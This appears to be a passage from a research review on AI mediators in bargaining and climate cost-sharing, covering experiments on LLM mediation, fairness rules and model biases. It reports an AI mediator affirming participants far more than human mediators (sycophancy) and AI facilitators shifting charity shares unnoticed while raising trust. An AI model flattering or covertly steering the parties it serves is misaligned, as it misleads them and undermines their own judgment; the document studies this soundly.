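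| Method | Preferred to the simple summary | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summary | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Habermolt's ranked vote | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The ranked vote produced the most widely acceptable statements, but they were little more than general directions. Low and colleagues conclude that a statement close to everyone's view tends to become generic, while naming an actor, a mechanism or a deadline loses support. The size of that loss is uncertain. The first judge's ratings showed a large loss and the second's a very small one, and no human rated the statements.

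### Opinions without a bill

The Habermas Machine's participants gave opinions on public policy that had no practical effect. In one experiment, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%, a shift that was only marginally significant. Nobody had to decide whose taxes or heating bills would pay for it. People may find it much easier to move towards a group's position when they have nothing to lose, so we can learn little from the results about distributive conflicts. Later experiments on two-party bargaining are closer to such conflicts because the parties have something to lose.

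Real stakes would also give people a reason to misrepresent their views, which the system assumes are sincere. Critiques increased the minority's weight in the experiments, so a party that expected to pay could object strongly to every draft in the hope of moving the next one closer to its position. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of such tactics are hard to predict, and they leave open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

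Agreed wording could easily hide disagreement about how to divide the cost. For example, an AI mediator might draft this statement for North, Middle and South: "Each country will pay a fair share that reflects its responsibility and its means." All three could sincerely endorse it. But North might take responsibility to mean current emissions and Middle might take it to mean past emissions, so each country could expect to pay its smallest share from the original table. Those payments would leave 30 of the 100 uncovered.

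The mediator could find the shortfall, which the endorsement ratings would not show, by privately asking each country what it expected to pay under the text. It could then draft a statement with actual amounts, or one saying that the countries agree to fund the programme but disagree about which emissions count. Either would probably get less support than the vague version. Vagueness can still be useful, as when it allowed governments to adopt a climate finance goal, provided that the parties know what they have left open.

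The designers regard negotiations between states as a speculative use. They suggest that the parties would first have to consent to the AI's involvement. They also suggest that it might handle only an opening phase, with existing methods of negotiation settling the details of high-stakes agreements, which for North, Middle and South include the entire division of costs.

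## AI mediators in two-party bargaining

In two experiments from 2026, researchers put an AI mediator between a buyer and a seller and offered participants more money for a better deal, whereas people who used the Habermas Machine gave up nothing by endorsing a statement. Both experiments mainly tested whether the AI could find joint gains. For North, Middle and South, finding joint gains would mean cutting the programme's cost from 100 to 80, but it would not settle who pays the 80.

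### A dispute over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) recruited 164 people online to play the seller in an angry dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one. The seller says the buyer misread the listing and refuses a refund. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to agree on how much of the price to refund, whether each review stays up, and whether anyone apologises. If either side walks away, nobody earns a bonus.

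An LLM always played the buyer. Of the sellers, 59 had no mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 55 had an AI mediator. The human mediators were online workers with no special training. They and the AI received nearly the same instructions to let the parties resolve the dispute themselves if possible, but to step in if the exchange turned hostile, stalled or rested on a misunderstanding. After each message, a small model rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and if the score was above seven, a larger model wrote an intervention.

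Before bargaining, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues to show how much each mattered to them. The AI buyer's priorities never changed. The table compares them with the priorities of the average seller and of an invented seller who cares mostly about reputation.

| Issue | AI buyer | Average seller | Invented seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 39 | 10 |
| Buyer's review | 14 | 30 | 70 |
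| Seller's review | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Receiving an apology | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Potential for joint gains | | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The last row applies the measure that Hale and Gratch used:

*potential for joint gains = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)*

Here *b* and *s* are the buyer's and seller's lists of points. To get *b · s*, we multiply the two sides' points on each issue and add up the results. The length of a list, |*b*| or |*s*|, is the square root of the sum of its squared points. The potential ranges from 0, when both sides have the same priorities and the fraction equals 1, to 1, when they care about entirely different things.

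Suppose the parties agree on a full refund and remove both reviews, but nobody apologises. The buyer scores 57 + 16 = 73. The invented seller also does well, scoring 70, because the refund hardly mattered to them, but the average seller does badly under the same deal, scoring only 30.

### Calmer sellers, but no clear rise in agreements

Disputes with an AI mediator ended in a walkout least often, but the differences were small.

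| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human | 50 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. If mediation had no effect, the probability of differences at least this large would be 53% (p = 0.53), and researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

The AI did better at calming people down. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI intervened to 0.18 just after. It did not fall significantly after human interventions, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have intervened. Positive emotion also rose after the AI's messages, but the difference between the three conditions was not significant.

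This result is less secure because another LLM scored these emotions. Its anger scores correlated moderately with human ratings (0.58), but its sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03) scores barely did, and the negative score is the sum of all three. For anger alone, the difference between the conditions fell just short of significance.

Evidence that the AI created value is weaker still. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI's advantage over human mediators grew with the potential for joint gains. It did for the sellers' own points (p = 0.04), but the effect was only marginally significant for the two sides' combined points, which measure joint gains (p = 0.056), and not significant for the buyers' points. A walkout also counted as zero points, so a higher total could mean better agreements or just more of them. Since this analysis left out the disputes with no mediator, it can't show that the AI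 was better than no mediator.

The clearest finding was that the AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to intervene, compared with 7% for human mediators. In one dispute, the AI suggested that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay for shipping, or keep it and receive a partial refund. Both options included updating the reviews. A typical human suggestion was that both sides would have to compromise. Specific offers plausibly help people find a deal, but the experiment did not test this.

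Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its 100 points. A mediator in a real dispute would rarely have this information, but the human mediators made little use of it.

### Learning what the parties want

A mediator normally has to learn the parties' priorities by asking. Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied this step on its own in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. In their first study, 38 students talked for about ten minutes with either an AI or a professional mediator to prepare for a dispute with roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. The AI's estimates of what the students wanted had an error about a third smaller than the professionals'.

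The AI mediator also agreed with the students too much, affirming what they had said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Afterwards, the students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. With so few students this is only a hint, but a mediator that flatters each side in private could send both into the joint session less willing to give way. Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask how a roommate might see things, and it affirmed students less often, in 16.8% of its messages.

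### A better deal after the first one

In 1985 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested that negotiators should first reach a deal in the ordinary way and then let a neutral expert look for a better one. The expert would talk to each side in confidence, and the new deal would replace the old one only if both sides preferred it. He called this a post-settlement settlement.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, used an LLM in the expert's role. Their 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the scenario, a geography teacher had bought the domain by mistake, and a small business owner wanted it. In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the treatment group, the LLM read the agreement and the chat, interviewed each person privately for three minutes, and drafted a replacement. The LLM could not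 see the confidential instructions describing each person's situation, but participants could share as much of them as they liked.

Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of the 75 pairs, or 87%. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair neither did.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Control | With the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the agreement | 4.90 | 5.64 |
| Agreement is fair to both sides | 4.84 | 5.55 |
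| Satisfied with the process | 5.20 | 5.84 |
| Other side is satisfied | 5.64 | 5.99 |
| Agreement is clear and easy to implement | 6.17 | 6.21 |

All of these differences except the last were statistically significant.

The LLM left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and lowered it in the other two. It added other terms, such as when the buyer would pay, who would handle the transfer and what the seller would guarantee about the domain. Only 12 of these pairs had included anything besides the price in their own agreement, and much of that just restated the price or the ownership.

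Earlier attempts at the same idea were much less successful. Yang and Nyarko describe a 1997 trial in which 14 pairs with an inefficient deal reached this stage and only three improved on it. In a larger study from 2016, 21 of 163 such pairs did. Those systems calculated improvements from preferences stated before the negotiation, and the parties had to reopen talks to adopt them. Some participants said that reopening talks brought back the unpleasant part of bargaining. An LLM can collect the parties' current preferences and write the whole proposal, which they only have to accept or reject.

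The new figure is not directly comparable because the earlier studies measured improvement and this one measured acceptance. It is reasonable to infer a Pareto improvement if both people accept a revised deal, but Yang and Nyarko did not score the agreements to check. They also told the treatment group in advance that the AI would look for "win-win improvements", and the control group had no interview. Some of the treatment group's extra satisfaction may therefore come from the attention they received in the interview or from the "win-win" label.

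The fairness ratings deserve particular caution because people considered their agreement fairer even though the price, which divided the money between them, had almost never changed. Perhaps the extra terms removed real worries about being cheated. But a mediator could also make an unequal division feel fairer by improving everything else in the deal, and a survey like this one would not show which had happened.

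### Why a fixed price makes it safer to be honest

A buyer who needs a domain name for a product launch next week has good reason to hide the deadline while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on $2,500, the seller cannot raise the price without the buyer's consent. The buyer can then reveal the deadline, and the seller can admit to wanting a quick sale. If they do not agree on new terms, the first deal still stands.

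Yang and Nyarko support this with a 2020 auction experiment. The suppliers knew the buyer's preferred project location, which was also the cheapest one for them. When they could recommend a location before the auction, only 42% recommended that one, since doing so could drive down the price. After the auction had settled the price, 94% of the winning suppliers recommended it.

Honesty is still not completely safe, because the parties have to divide any new gain. Suppose a quick transfer is worth $500 to the buyer and costs the seller $50. If the mediator splits the $450 gain equally, the buyer pays an extra $275, which covers the seller's cost and half of the gain. If the buyer claims that speed is worth only $200, the gain appears to be $150 and the extra payment falls to $125, so the buyer saves $150 by understating the benefit.

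The LLM mostly avoided this problem by leaving the price unchanged in its proposals. That probably made it easier to answer honestly, but it also limited the proposals to terms that both sides could accept without compensation. It also helped that participants were told in the bonus rules that they were not competing with each other and could both earn the full amount.

### What a go-between cannot find out

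Older theoretical work gives a reason to doubt that confidential interviews help opponents who have no first deal to fall back on. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) analysed a mediator who carries information between two countries close to war.

Two countries dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, the first can expect 30 after its losses. The second can expect 50 if its losses from war are low and 10 if they are high. The first country considers these two cases equally likely. It makes a single demand, and the second either accepts it or fights.

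If the first country demands 50, the second accepts whether or not war is expensive. If the first demands 90, the second accepts only if war is expensive, so half the time the first gets 90 and half the time it goes to war and gets 30. That averages 60, more than the certain 50, so the first country demands 90 and accepts an even chance of war.

A mediator might try to prevent this by asking the second country in private how costly war would be for it. If the mediator passes on the answer and the first country believes it, the second country keeps 10 if it admits to high costs and 50 if it claims low costs. It will therefore always claim low costs, and the first country can learn nothing from the answer. If the mediator can't credibly pass anything on, the second country has no reason to lie, but an honest answer doesn't affect the outcome.

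Fey and Ramsay proved that mediated talks can achieve exactly what direct talks can, whatever the mediator's preferences and however many rounds of private meetings take place. The result requires that the mediator knows only what the parties reveal, that it has no rewards or threats to offer, that either side can reject any settlement, and that the hidden information concerns each side's own costs or resolve.

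Most of these conditions would also apply to an AI mediator among governments. North might say in confidence that it would rather have no agreement than pay more than 35, whether or not this was true, and an LLM would have no way to check. The anonymous exercises in the EU talks required less sensitive information, since no country had to reveal the worst terms it would accept.

Fey and Ramsay cite research on international disputes estimating that mediation succeeds about 40% of the time when the mediator is well informed about the parties, but only about 1% when it has no independent information. An AI mediator might be useful for checking emissions data or the cost of a power station, but it could not look up how much a government is secretly willing to pay.

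The theorem covers direct conflicts of interest, and Fey and Ramsay point out that mediation can help in some other situations. The theorem also assumes that each side already knows what a settlement is worth to it. In Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024), the mediator meets each party privately several times, proposing terms and helping the party gradually learn what a settlement is worth to it. Under the paper's assumptions, the parties can always reach an efficient settlement. The assumption that parties start out unsure of a settlement's value seems to fit someone who has never thought about who should pay the transfer fee for a web domain better than it fits a finance ministry.

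Neither 2026 experiment really tested the objection. Hale and Gratch gave the mediators the parties' priorities and paid sellers according to the priorities the sellers had stated, which discouraged lying. Yang and Nyarko asked for private information only when it had lost much of its strategic value.

### When there is only a fixed amount to divide

The domain sale had a price before the AI became involved, and the AI kept it. In the jersey dispute, the parties did disagree about something like responsibility, because the refund arguably depends on whether the seller's listing or the buyer's reading was at fault. The AI could leave that question unanswered, treat the refund as one of four items, and look for something to exchange for it. This is often sensible in a quarrel over a jersey, but North and Middle can't avoid choosing between past and current emissions by trading other things.

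No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested an LLM mediator between two parties who each stand to lose money and who disagree about which fairness principle should decide the division. A few have tested parts of this problem.

*AI vs. Human Mediation in Negotiations* (Li, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, comes closest to testing a purely distributive dispute. One player proposed how to split 40 units of money and the other accepted or refused, for up to three rounds. After a refusal, some pairs received a suggestion from an AI mediator, while others had a human mediator who could pass on an AI-written suggestion or stay silent. All 25 pairs without a mediator eventually reached agreement, as did 98% of pairs in the AI group and 95% in the human group, so mediation could hardly have raised the agreement rate. The suggestions were brief prompts, such as advice to offer a more even split,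 so they already contained a principle of fair division. Equal shares are an obvious choice when nobody has earned the money or caused any harm, but Brazil argued in 1997 that countries were not in that position.

Platforms that follow fixed rules instead of using an LLM also have a principle built in. *Online Dispute Resolution* (Hakimov, 2026) is a registered experiment in which pairs divide 100 points and each person has a private fallback if they fail to agree. When their demands are incompatible, one version of the platform estimates each person's fallback from their demand and recommends that they get that amount plus half of what remains. If it estimates fallbacks of 40 and 30, it recommends 55 and 45. Giving more to the person with the better fallback is standard in bargaining theory, but a poor country would not accept it as fair. The sessions took place in June 2026, but the registry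 lists no results yet. Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026) plan to compare another rule-based system with free bargaining in *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, which will continue until March 2027.

*AI Mediation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, recounts an anecdote about a landlord and a tenant who were deadlocked over a sum of money. Their mediator asked ChatGPT for a figure, kept it secret, and got both sides to agree to accept it if they still couldn't settle. They resumed bargaining and settled at $270,000, just below the hidden figure of $275,000. The threat of an unknown number seems to have helped them settle, but the parties had agreed to let the AI impose an outcome, so its role was closer to an arbitrator's than a mediator's. Governments have never accepted such an arrangement for their climate targets.

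*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* studied court-connected mediation in a web-based experiment with 1,000 participants. According to its 2025 conference abstract, participants often judged AI-written settlement plans fairer and more accurate than human-written ones, but AI authorship had no significant effect on their willingness to accept a plan.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a division based on values, though it used groups of three. In the study, 879 people helped allocate $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each round, a group discussed three of the charities for five minutes, and then each member proposed a division. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout, so everyone had a reason to converge. Participants were not dividing their own money, but they had to weigh causes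 such as disaster relief and conservation against each other, and no trade could make every cause better off.

The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement in either study. Participants still preferred having one, mostly because they felt it included everyone, although the transcripts showed that participation had not become more equal. In an exploratory analysis that needs confirming, Parisi and colleagues found that the facilitators also changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. This shift could not be detected from overall agreement, which did not change. In the three-country example, a shift of 5.5 points would be more than half of what South pays when shares follow income. Participants also reported greater trust in the process under the same conditions in which the AI was steering it.

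## Fairness rules that AI systems learn and apply

In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, AI facilitators shifted money from some causes to others without changing how much people agreed. An AI mediator that drafts a division of costs could do the same, so the parties have reason to ask what standard of fairness it applies. Its designers may have trained it to follow one, or it may have learned one from its training text.

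### A rule trained on votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained a fairness rule. Groups of four people played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Each player chose how many coins to pay into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the four.

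The researchers compared three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule gives each player back what they paid in, plus the growth on it. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at the fraction of their coins that each player paid in:

*payout = fund × own fraction / sum of all four fractions*

In this invented round, the players pay in 8 coins, which grow to 12.8.

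| Player | Coins received | Coins paid in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich player | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Poor player A | 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Poor player B | 2 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Poor player C | 2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The strict egalitarian rule pays C for doing nothing, and contributions under it fell over time in the experiment. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player gets back only 3.2 of the 5 coins. Poorer players quickly learned to pay in more under this rule, but the richer player's contributions stayed flat, which left less to share.

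To find a rule that people would vote for, the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how about 4,000 earlier participants had played. Like real players, these simulated players tended to vote for the rule that paid them more relative to the coins they had received. A second AI system then divided the fund in thousands of simulated games and adjusted its rule to win more votes.

The researchers tested the AI's rule on 2,508 new participants, who played ten rounds under it and ten under another rule before voting on which to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. The last result depended on how unequal the players were. The AI's rule won 64.5% when everyone received 10 coins but only 43.5% when the three poorer players received 2 each. In a separate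 test at one level of inequality, 63% of players preferred it to human referees, who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for every vote they received.

The AI found a hybrid rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it measured what players paid in against what they had, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who paid in less than about half of their coins. In climate terms, this looks like sharing burdens by capability with a penalty for free riders, though that comparison is an inference. The rule has no counterpart to historical responsibility, because players received their coins by chance and nobody had harmed anyone.

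### What a majority can impose

A rule can win a vote and still be unfair to those who voted against it. In this game, the best predictor of a player's vote was which rule they thought would leave them personally better off, so the votes reflected self-interest at least as much as fairness.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority". They consider it less serious in their game because the poorer players outnumbered the richer one, as poorer people do in real economies. They suggest that designers could add protections for particular groups to the goal the AI pursues. Somebody would then have to choose the groups, much as researchers who calculate fair shares must choose which principles to include.

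Another of their experiments shows that the richer player, though outnumbered, was protected by being able to withhold coins. They trained a second rule on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. Where players started unequal, this rule paid mostly the three poorer ones and neglected the richer one, who soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out. Overall, 57.2% of real players preferred the original rule. A small island state that emits almost nothing has no such leverage over the climate, and would depend much more on its power to block a consensus. A mediator trained on majority approval could easily miss this difference in leverage.

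*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh, 2022) objects to calling this method "Democratic AI". It argues that democracy also needs leadership, organised groups and deliberation, in which people may change their minds, and that adding up existing preferences leaves no room for this. It also cites the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who holds that some conflicts can't or shouldn't be reconciled. Koster and colleagues had already said that they were proposing a research method and that people should still decide on policy. This answers the fear of government by AI but not the point about deliberation, since the procedure gave players no chance to argue about the rules.

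Follow-up work has not settled which goal to train AI systems on. *HCMD-zero* (2022) tested another rule trained to win votes in a similar game. It won 54.3% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of statistical significance. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) dropped votes and trained an AI to maximise the group's total earnings. In its game, the AI gave four players resources from a shared pool, and whatever they returned grew by 40%. When everyone received equal amounts, the pool usually collapsed. When each player's allocation depended on what they had last returned, some players' allocations fell to zero and could never recover, and no game ended with all four still taking part.

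The AI briefly cut off players who returned too little and adjusted its generosity according to how full the pool was. Players earned about 150% more than under the best of the simple rules, with less inequality. The pool lasted to the final round in 65% of games, and in 55% of those games all four players were still active at the end. The researchers then wrote a simpler version that they could explain, and players preferred it. This is encouraging for designing mediators whose proposals are both effective and understandable. But every game began with a full pool. In the climate case, some countries had used up much of the pool before others arrived, and the goal of maximising future earnings does not require a system to account for that.

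### Envy-freeness and proportionality

Most people who use an AI mediator will use a general-purpose language model that nobody has trained on a division game. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested the fairness judgments of such models by giving them the same questions that 150 people had answered. In most of the questions, four pirates have found ten items of treasure. Each respondent, whether a person or a model, is told what each item is worth to them and which items they receive, then says whether the share is acceptable or whether they would rather swap with another pirate.

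The study used two main standards from the mathematics of fair division. A division is envy-free if nobody would prefer another person's bundle to their own. It is proportional if each of *n* people receives at least 1/*n* of the total value, as they themselves see it:

*envy-free: value of own bundle ≥ value of every other bundle*

*proportional: value of own bundle ≥ value of all the items / n*

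Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla divide a car, a piano, a painting and a lamp, which Anna values at 40, 35, 20 and 5. She receives the piano, Ben the car and the painting, and Carla the lamp. Anna has 35 out of 100, slightly more than a third, so her share is proportional. But Ben's bundle is worth 60 to her, so she envies him. Envy-freeness is the stricter standard, because anyone who values their own bundle at least as highly as each of the others must have at least an average share.

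Sometimes no division meets either standard, as when two people want the same house. Researchers therefore also use weaker standards, including one that allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's bundle would eliminate it. Anna's share meets this weaker standard because, without the car, Ben would have only the painting, which is worth 20 to her.

### How closely models matched people

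The seven models in the main comparison gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. Random guessing would match about half of yes-or-no answers. People disagreed with one another, so no model could have matched them all. The models did best on very small and very large shares, where people mostly agreed.

Larger models did not agree with people more. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), agreed most, and DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, agreed least. The table shows how often people and three of the models treated a share as fair under each form of the question.

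| | People | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said their share was acceptable | 73% | 63% | 25% | 30% |
| Kept their share when offered a swap | 31% | 26% | 46% | 26% |
| Agreement with people, all questions | | 67% | 55% | 61% |

People and most models approved fewer shares when the question mentioned a swap, but DeepSeek-R1 approved more. Changing "acceptable" to "fair" also made models approve fewer shares. When a share met only one of the weaker standards, people accepted it about half the time. Most models accepted such shares far less often, and the advanced reasoning models almost never did. However, most models approved envy-free shares more often than people did.

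Han and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of three models. When the models saw only their own bundle, they mostly checked whether it was proportional. When the question offered a swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. Whoever writes the question may therefore choose the standard of fairness without realising it.

The models accepted swaps that benefited both sides in more than 80% of cases, compared with less than half for people. But most models never accepted a swap that helped someone else and left them worse off, while a substantial share of people did. The models were judging their own shares, so these results apply more directly to an AI delegate than to a mediator. A delegate that behaved this way could refuse a deal its user would have accepted. Training two models on the human answers didn't solve the problem. One improved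 on some questions by copying the most common answer, and the other got much worse on the swap questions.

Need, merit and past disadvantage, which are central to climate disputes, played no part in the study. Its standards treat all four pirates alike. If they are applied directly to a cost of 100 that North, Middle and South must share, and each country simply wants to pay less, the only division without envy is 33.3 each, which is also the only proportional one. South would then pay more than three times what it pays when shares follow income or past emissions. A designer could avoid this by first giving the countries different entitlements, but the countries disagree about what those entitlements should be.

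### A view from everywhere

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) makes a more hopeful case for AI judgments of fairness. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked people to choose principles of justice as if they did not know their own class, race, talents or beliefs. Critics reply that nobody can forget who they are, and that people who try may also forget what disadvantage is like. Neuman points out that a language model has no class or nationality to forget, yet it has learned from the writing of people in many positions. Its judgments might therefore offer a "view from everywhere".

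He treats this as a hypothesis and gives four possible reasons why a model might sound impartial. The model might apply a principle consistently whoever benefits, average the opinions in its training text, repeat the views of the educated institutions that produced much of that text, or use the inclusive language that its developers rewarded. The answers could look much the same in each case.

Neuman proposes tests to tell these apart. Researchers could describe invented peoples with different incomes and risks, then see whether a model's answer changes when familiar names replace the invented ones. They could also compare a model before and after its developers train it to be helpful, or reverse the usual roles so that a historically dominant group is the poorest.

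Han and colleagues' findings count against the strong version of the idea. An impartial judge shouldn't change its standard because someone mentions a swap, and models that share a view from everywhere shouldn't differ as much as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 do. People are also sensitive to wording, so the models may be no worse than human judges, but Neuman's argument holds only if they are better. The pirate questions didn't include anyone in need, so they can't show whether a model would protect the worst off.

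Neuman wants AI to have only an advisory role. Training text over-represents wealthy, literate and English-speaking people, and he sees no neutral way to correct this, because deciding how much weight each group deserves is itself a question of justice. He also warns against using a model to represent an affected community instead of consulting its members.

### Richer and poorer countries

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) ran a test close to one of Neuman's. They told five models to act as a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. The two had the same academic rank, but one came from the Global North and the other from the Global South, roughly the developed and developing countries. The models made more than 300,000 choices.

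| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimate if both countries had equal incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 15% | 11–13% |

The three large models mostly favoured people from poorer countries. They chose people from Ethiopia and Rwanda in nearly every comparison and people from Qatar and Saudi Arabia much less often, although the study counted all four countries as part of the Global South. This pattern is closer to a capability rule than to the climate convention's fixed list of developed countries. The two small models favoured people from the Global North regardless of national income.

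AlDahoul and colleagues note that a preference for people from poorer countries is a defensible way to choose between otherwise identical requests. But the models had no information about the individuals except their rank and country, so a wealthy Ethiopian would have benefited too. In 3.3% of its responses Claude declined to choose, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory. Listing the person from the Global South first multiplied the odds of choosing them by 4.5.

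Large and small models may differ because of their size, their training text or the values their developers trained into them, and this experiment can't separate these causes. In mediation, the choice of model could decide which country benefits. North could reasonably object to one model and South to another, even if neither government knew why the models differed.

Other studies suggest that the direction of bias also depends on the task. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models associated countries in the Global South, especially in Africa and parts of Asia, with lower credibility and weaker resilience in humanitarian crises. The pattern was similar in English, Russian and Chinese. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions that forced models to choose between regions. Bias scores ranged from 9.5 for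 GPT-3.5 to 2.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

These experiments used different questions, so they don't contradict each other. An AI mediator might favour South when deciding who needs help, then give too little weight to South's own estimate of what a flood had cost. Checking only one of these judgments would falsely reassure the parties.

### Recognising principles in climate speeches

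A mediator with no bias of its own would still have to recognise which principle a party was using. Van Santen (2024), in *Towards Just Policy*, a master's thesis, tested this on 51 speeches from UN climate conferences. She labelled 1,543 sentences by hand and found that 267 of them made a relevant claim about what ought to happen. She then sorted these into five principles, with a further category for general claims that fitted none of them:

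- egalitarian: reduce inequality
- utilitarian: maximise total welfare
- prioritarian: help the worst off first
- sufficientarian: bring everyone up to a minimum
- libertarian: protect freedom and oppose forced redistribution

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, agreed with her on about two thirds of the relevant sentences in the main set. In a smaller test set it agreed on 51%, or 61% when the instructions included examples. It was good at spotting prioritarian claims but missed both sufficientarian sentences in the test set. Identifying which sentences were relevant was also difficult, with an accuracy of around 60%. Repeated runs gave conflicting labels for about a tenth of the sentences.

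Newer models would probably do better, but many of the errors involved sentences that van Santen also found hard to classify. She warns that using a model for this work can give "a false sense of objectivity". The model took about 30 seconds per speech, compared with about 20 minutes for her, so a busy mediator would be tempted to rely on it.

Even if every label were correct, people could still disagree about how to summarise them. By van Santen's count, the prioritarian principle appeared in the most sentences, but the utilitarian principle was dominant in the most speeches. Her five principles also don't include historical responsibility, which she recorded separately as a division "proportional to contribution". A mediator that reported only the principles would therefore leave out the argument Brazil made in 1997.

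## AI models of climate negotiations and tools for delegates

Some researchers use AI agents to represent countries in simulated climate negotiations. If the simulations are realistic enough, a government or mediator could use them to test a penalty or bargaining procedure before proposing it. Delegates to the real talks have started using AI tools to read documents and prepare their positions.

### Countries as learning agents

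In 2022 Tianyu Zhang and colleagues introduced RICE-N, which added negotiation to an older economic model that divides the world into regions. The regions first negotiate agreements and then choose their climate and economic policies. Each region is an AI agent that learns to raise its score by trial and error over many games.

Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, combined this kind of negotiation with a more detailed climate model. Four identical countries play from 2016 to 2085, and each year has three stages:

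1. Each country makes an offer to each of the others, promising a level of effort to cut methane and requesting one in return. The level can be none, half or full.
2. Each country accepts or rejects the offers it has received.
3. Each country decides how much it will actually do about energy, methane and land use, and how much to spend on protecting itself from climate damage.

At the end of the year, each country receives a score:

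*score = −(climate damage + cost of policies + fine for breaking an agreement)*

Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so 10% more warming causes about 46% more damage. Because all four countries share the benefits of any cut, each gains by doing less than the others. With damage set at a medium level, each country lost 21.78 points over the game when all four made the same effort. When one did less, that country lost 21.69 points and the other three lost 21.87 each.

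The researchers varied the fine for doing less than promised and trained the agents three times at each level. The table shows the results for medium damage, with fines excluded from the losses.

| Fine | Combined loss of the four countries | Peak warming | Highest average effort any country agreed to (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | 1.54–1.56°C | |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.68 |
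| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.32 |
| Equal effort by all, for comparison | 87.1 | 1.51°C | |

Without a fine, the agents did worse than if they had all made the same effort. With a low fine they did better, although they broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. A medium fine ended the violations. With a high fine, the agents avoided ambitious promises, which Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present as a trade-off between enforcement and participation. The evidence is weak, because the best of the three high-fine runs almost matched the medium-fine runs, and peak warming hardly changed.

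A fine is also the part of the design governments are least likely to copy. Brazil proposed one in 1997, but the Paris Agreement has none. The model's results are not forecasts, since even in the runs without a fine, warming peaked about a degree below the 2.6°C that the UN expects from current plans. The researchers call the model a proof of concept.

Identical countries would also have no reason to argue about fairness. If North, Middle and South had the same incomes and the same past and current emissions, every row of the original table would give each a third of the cost.

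### Equity as a measurement

*Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Biswas, Osika and colleagues, 2025) modelled 12 unequal regions from 2015 to 2300. Every year, each region chose what fraction of its emissions to eliminate and how much of its income to invest. The researchers trained the agents under 100 weightings of two goals, a lower global temperature and a larger world economy. This produced 22 policies, none of which beat another on both goals.

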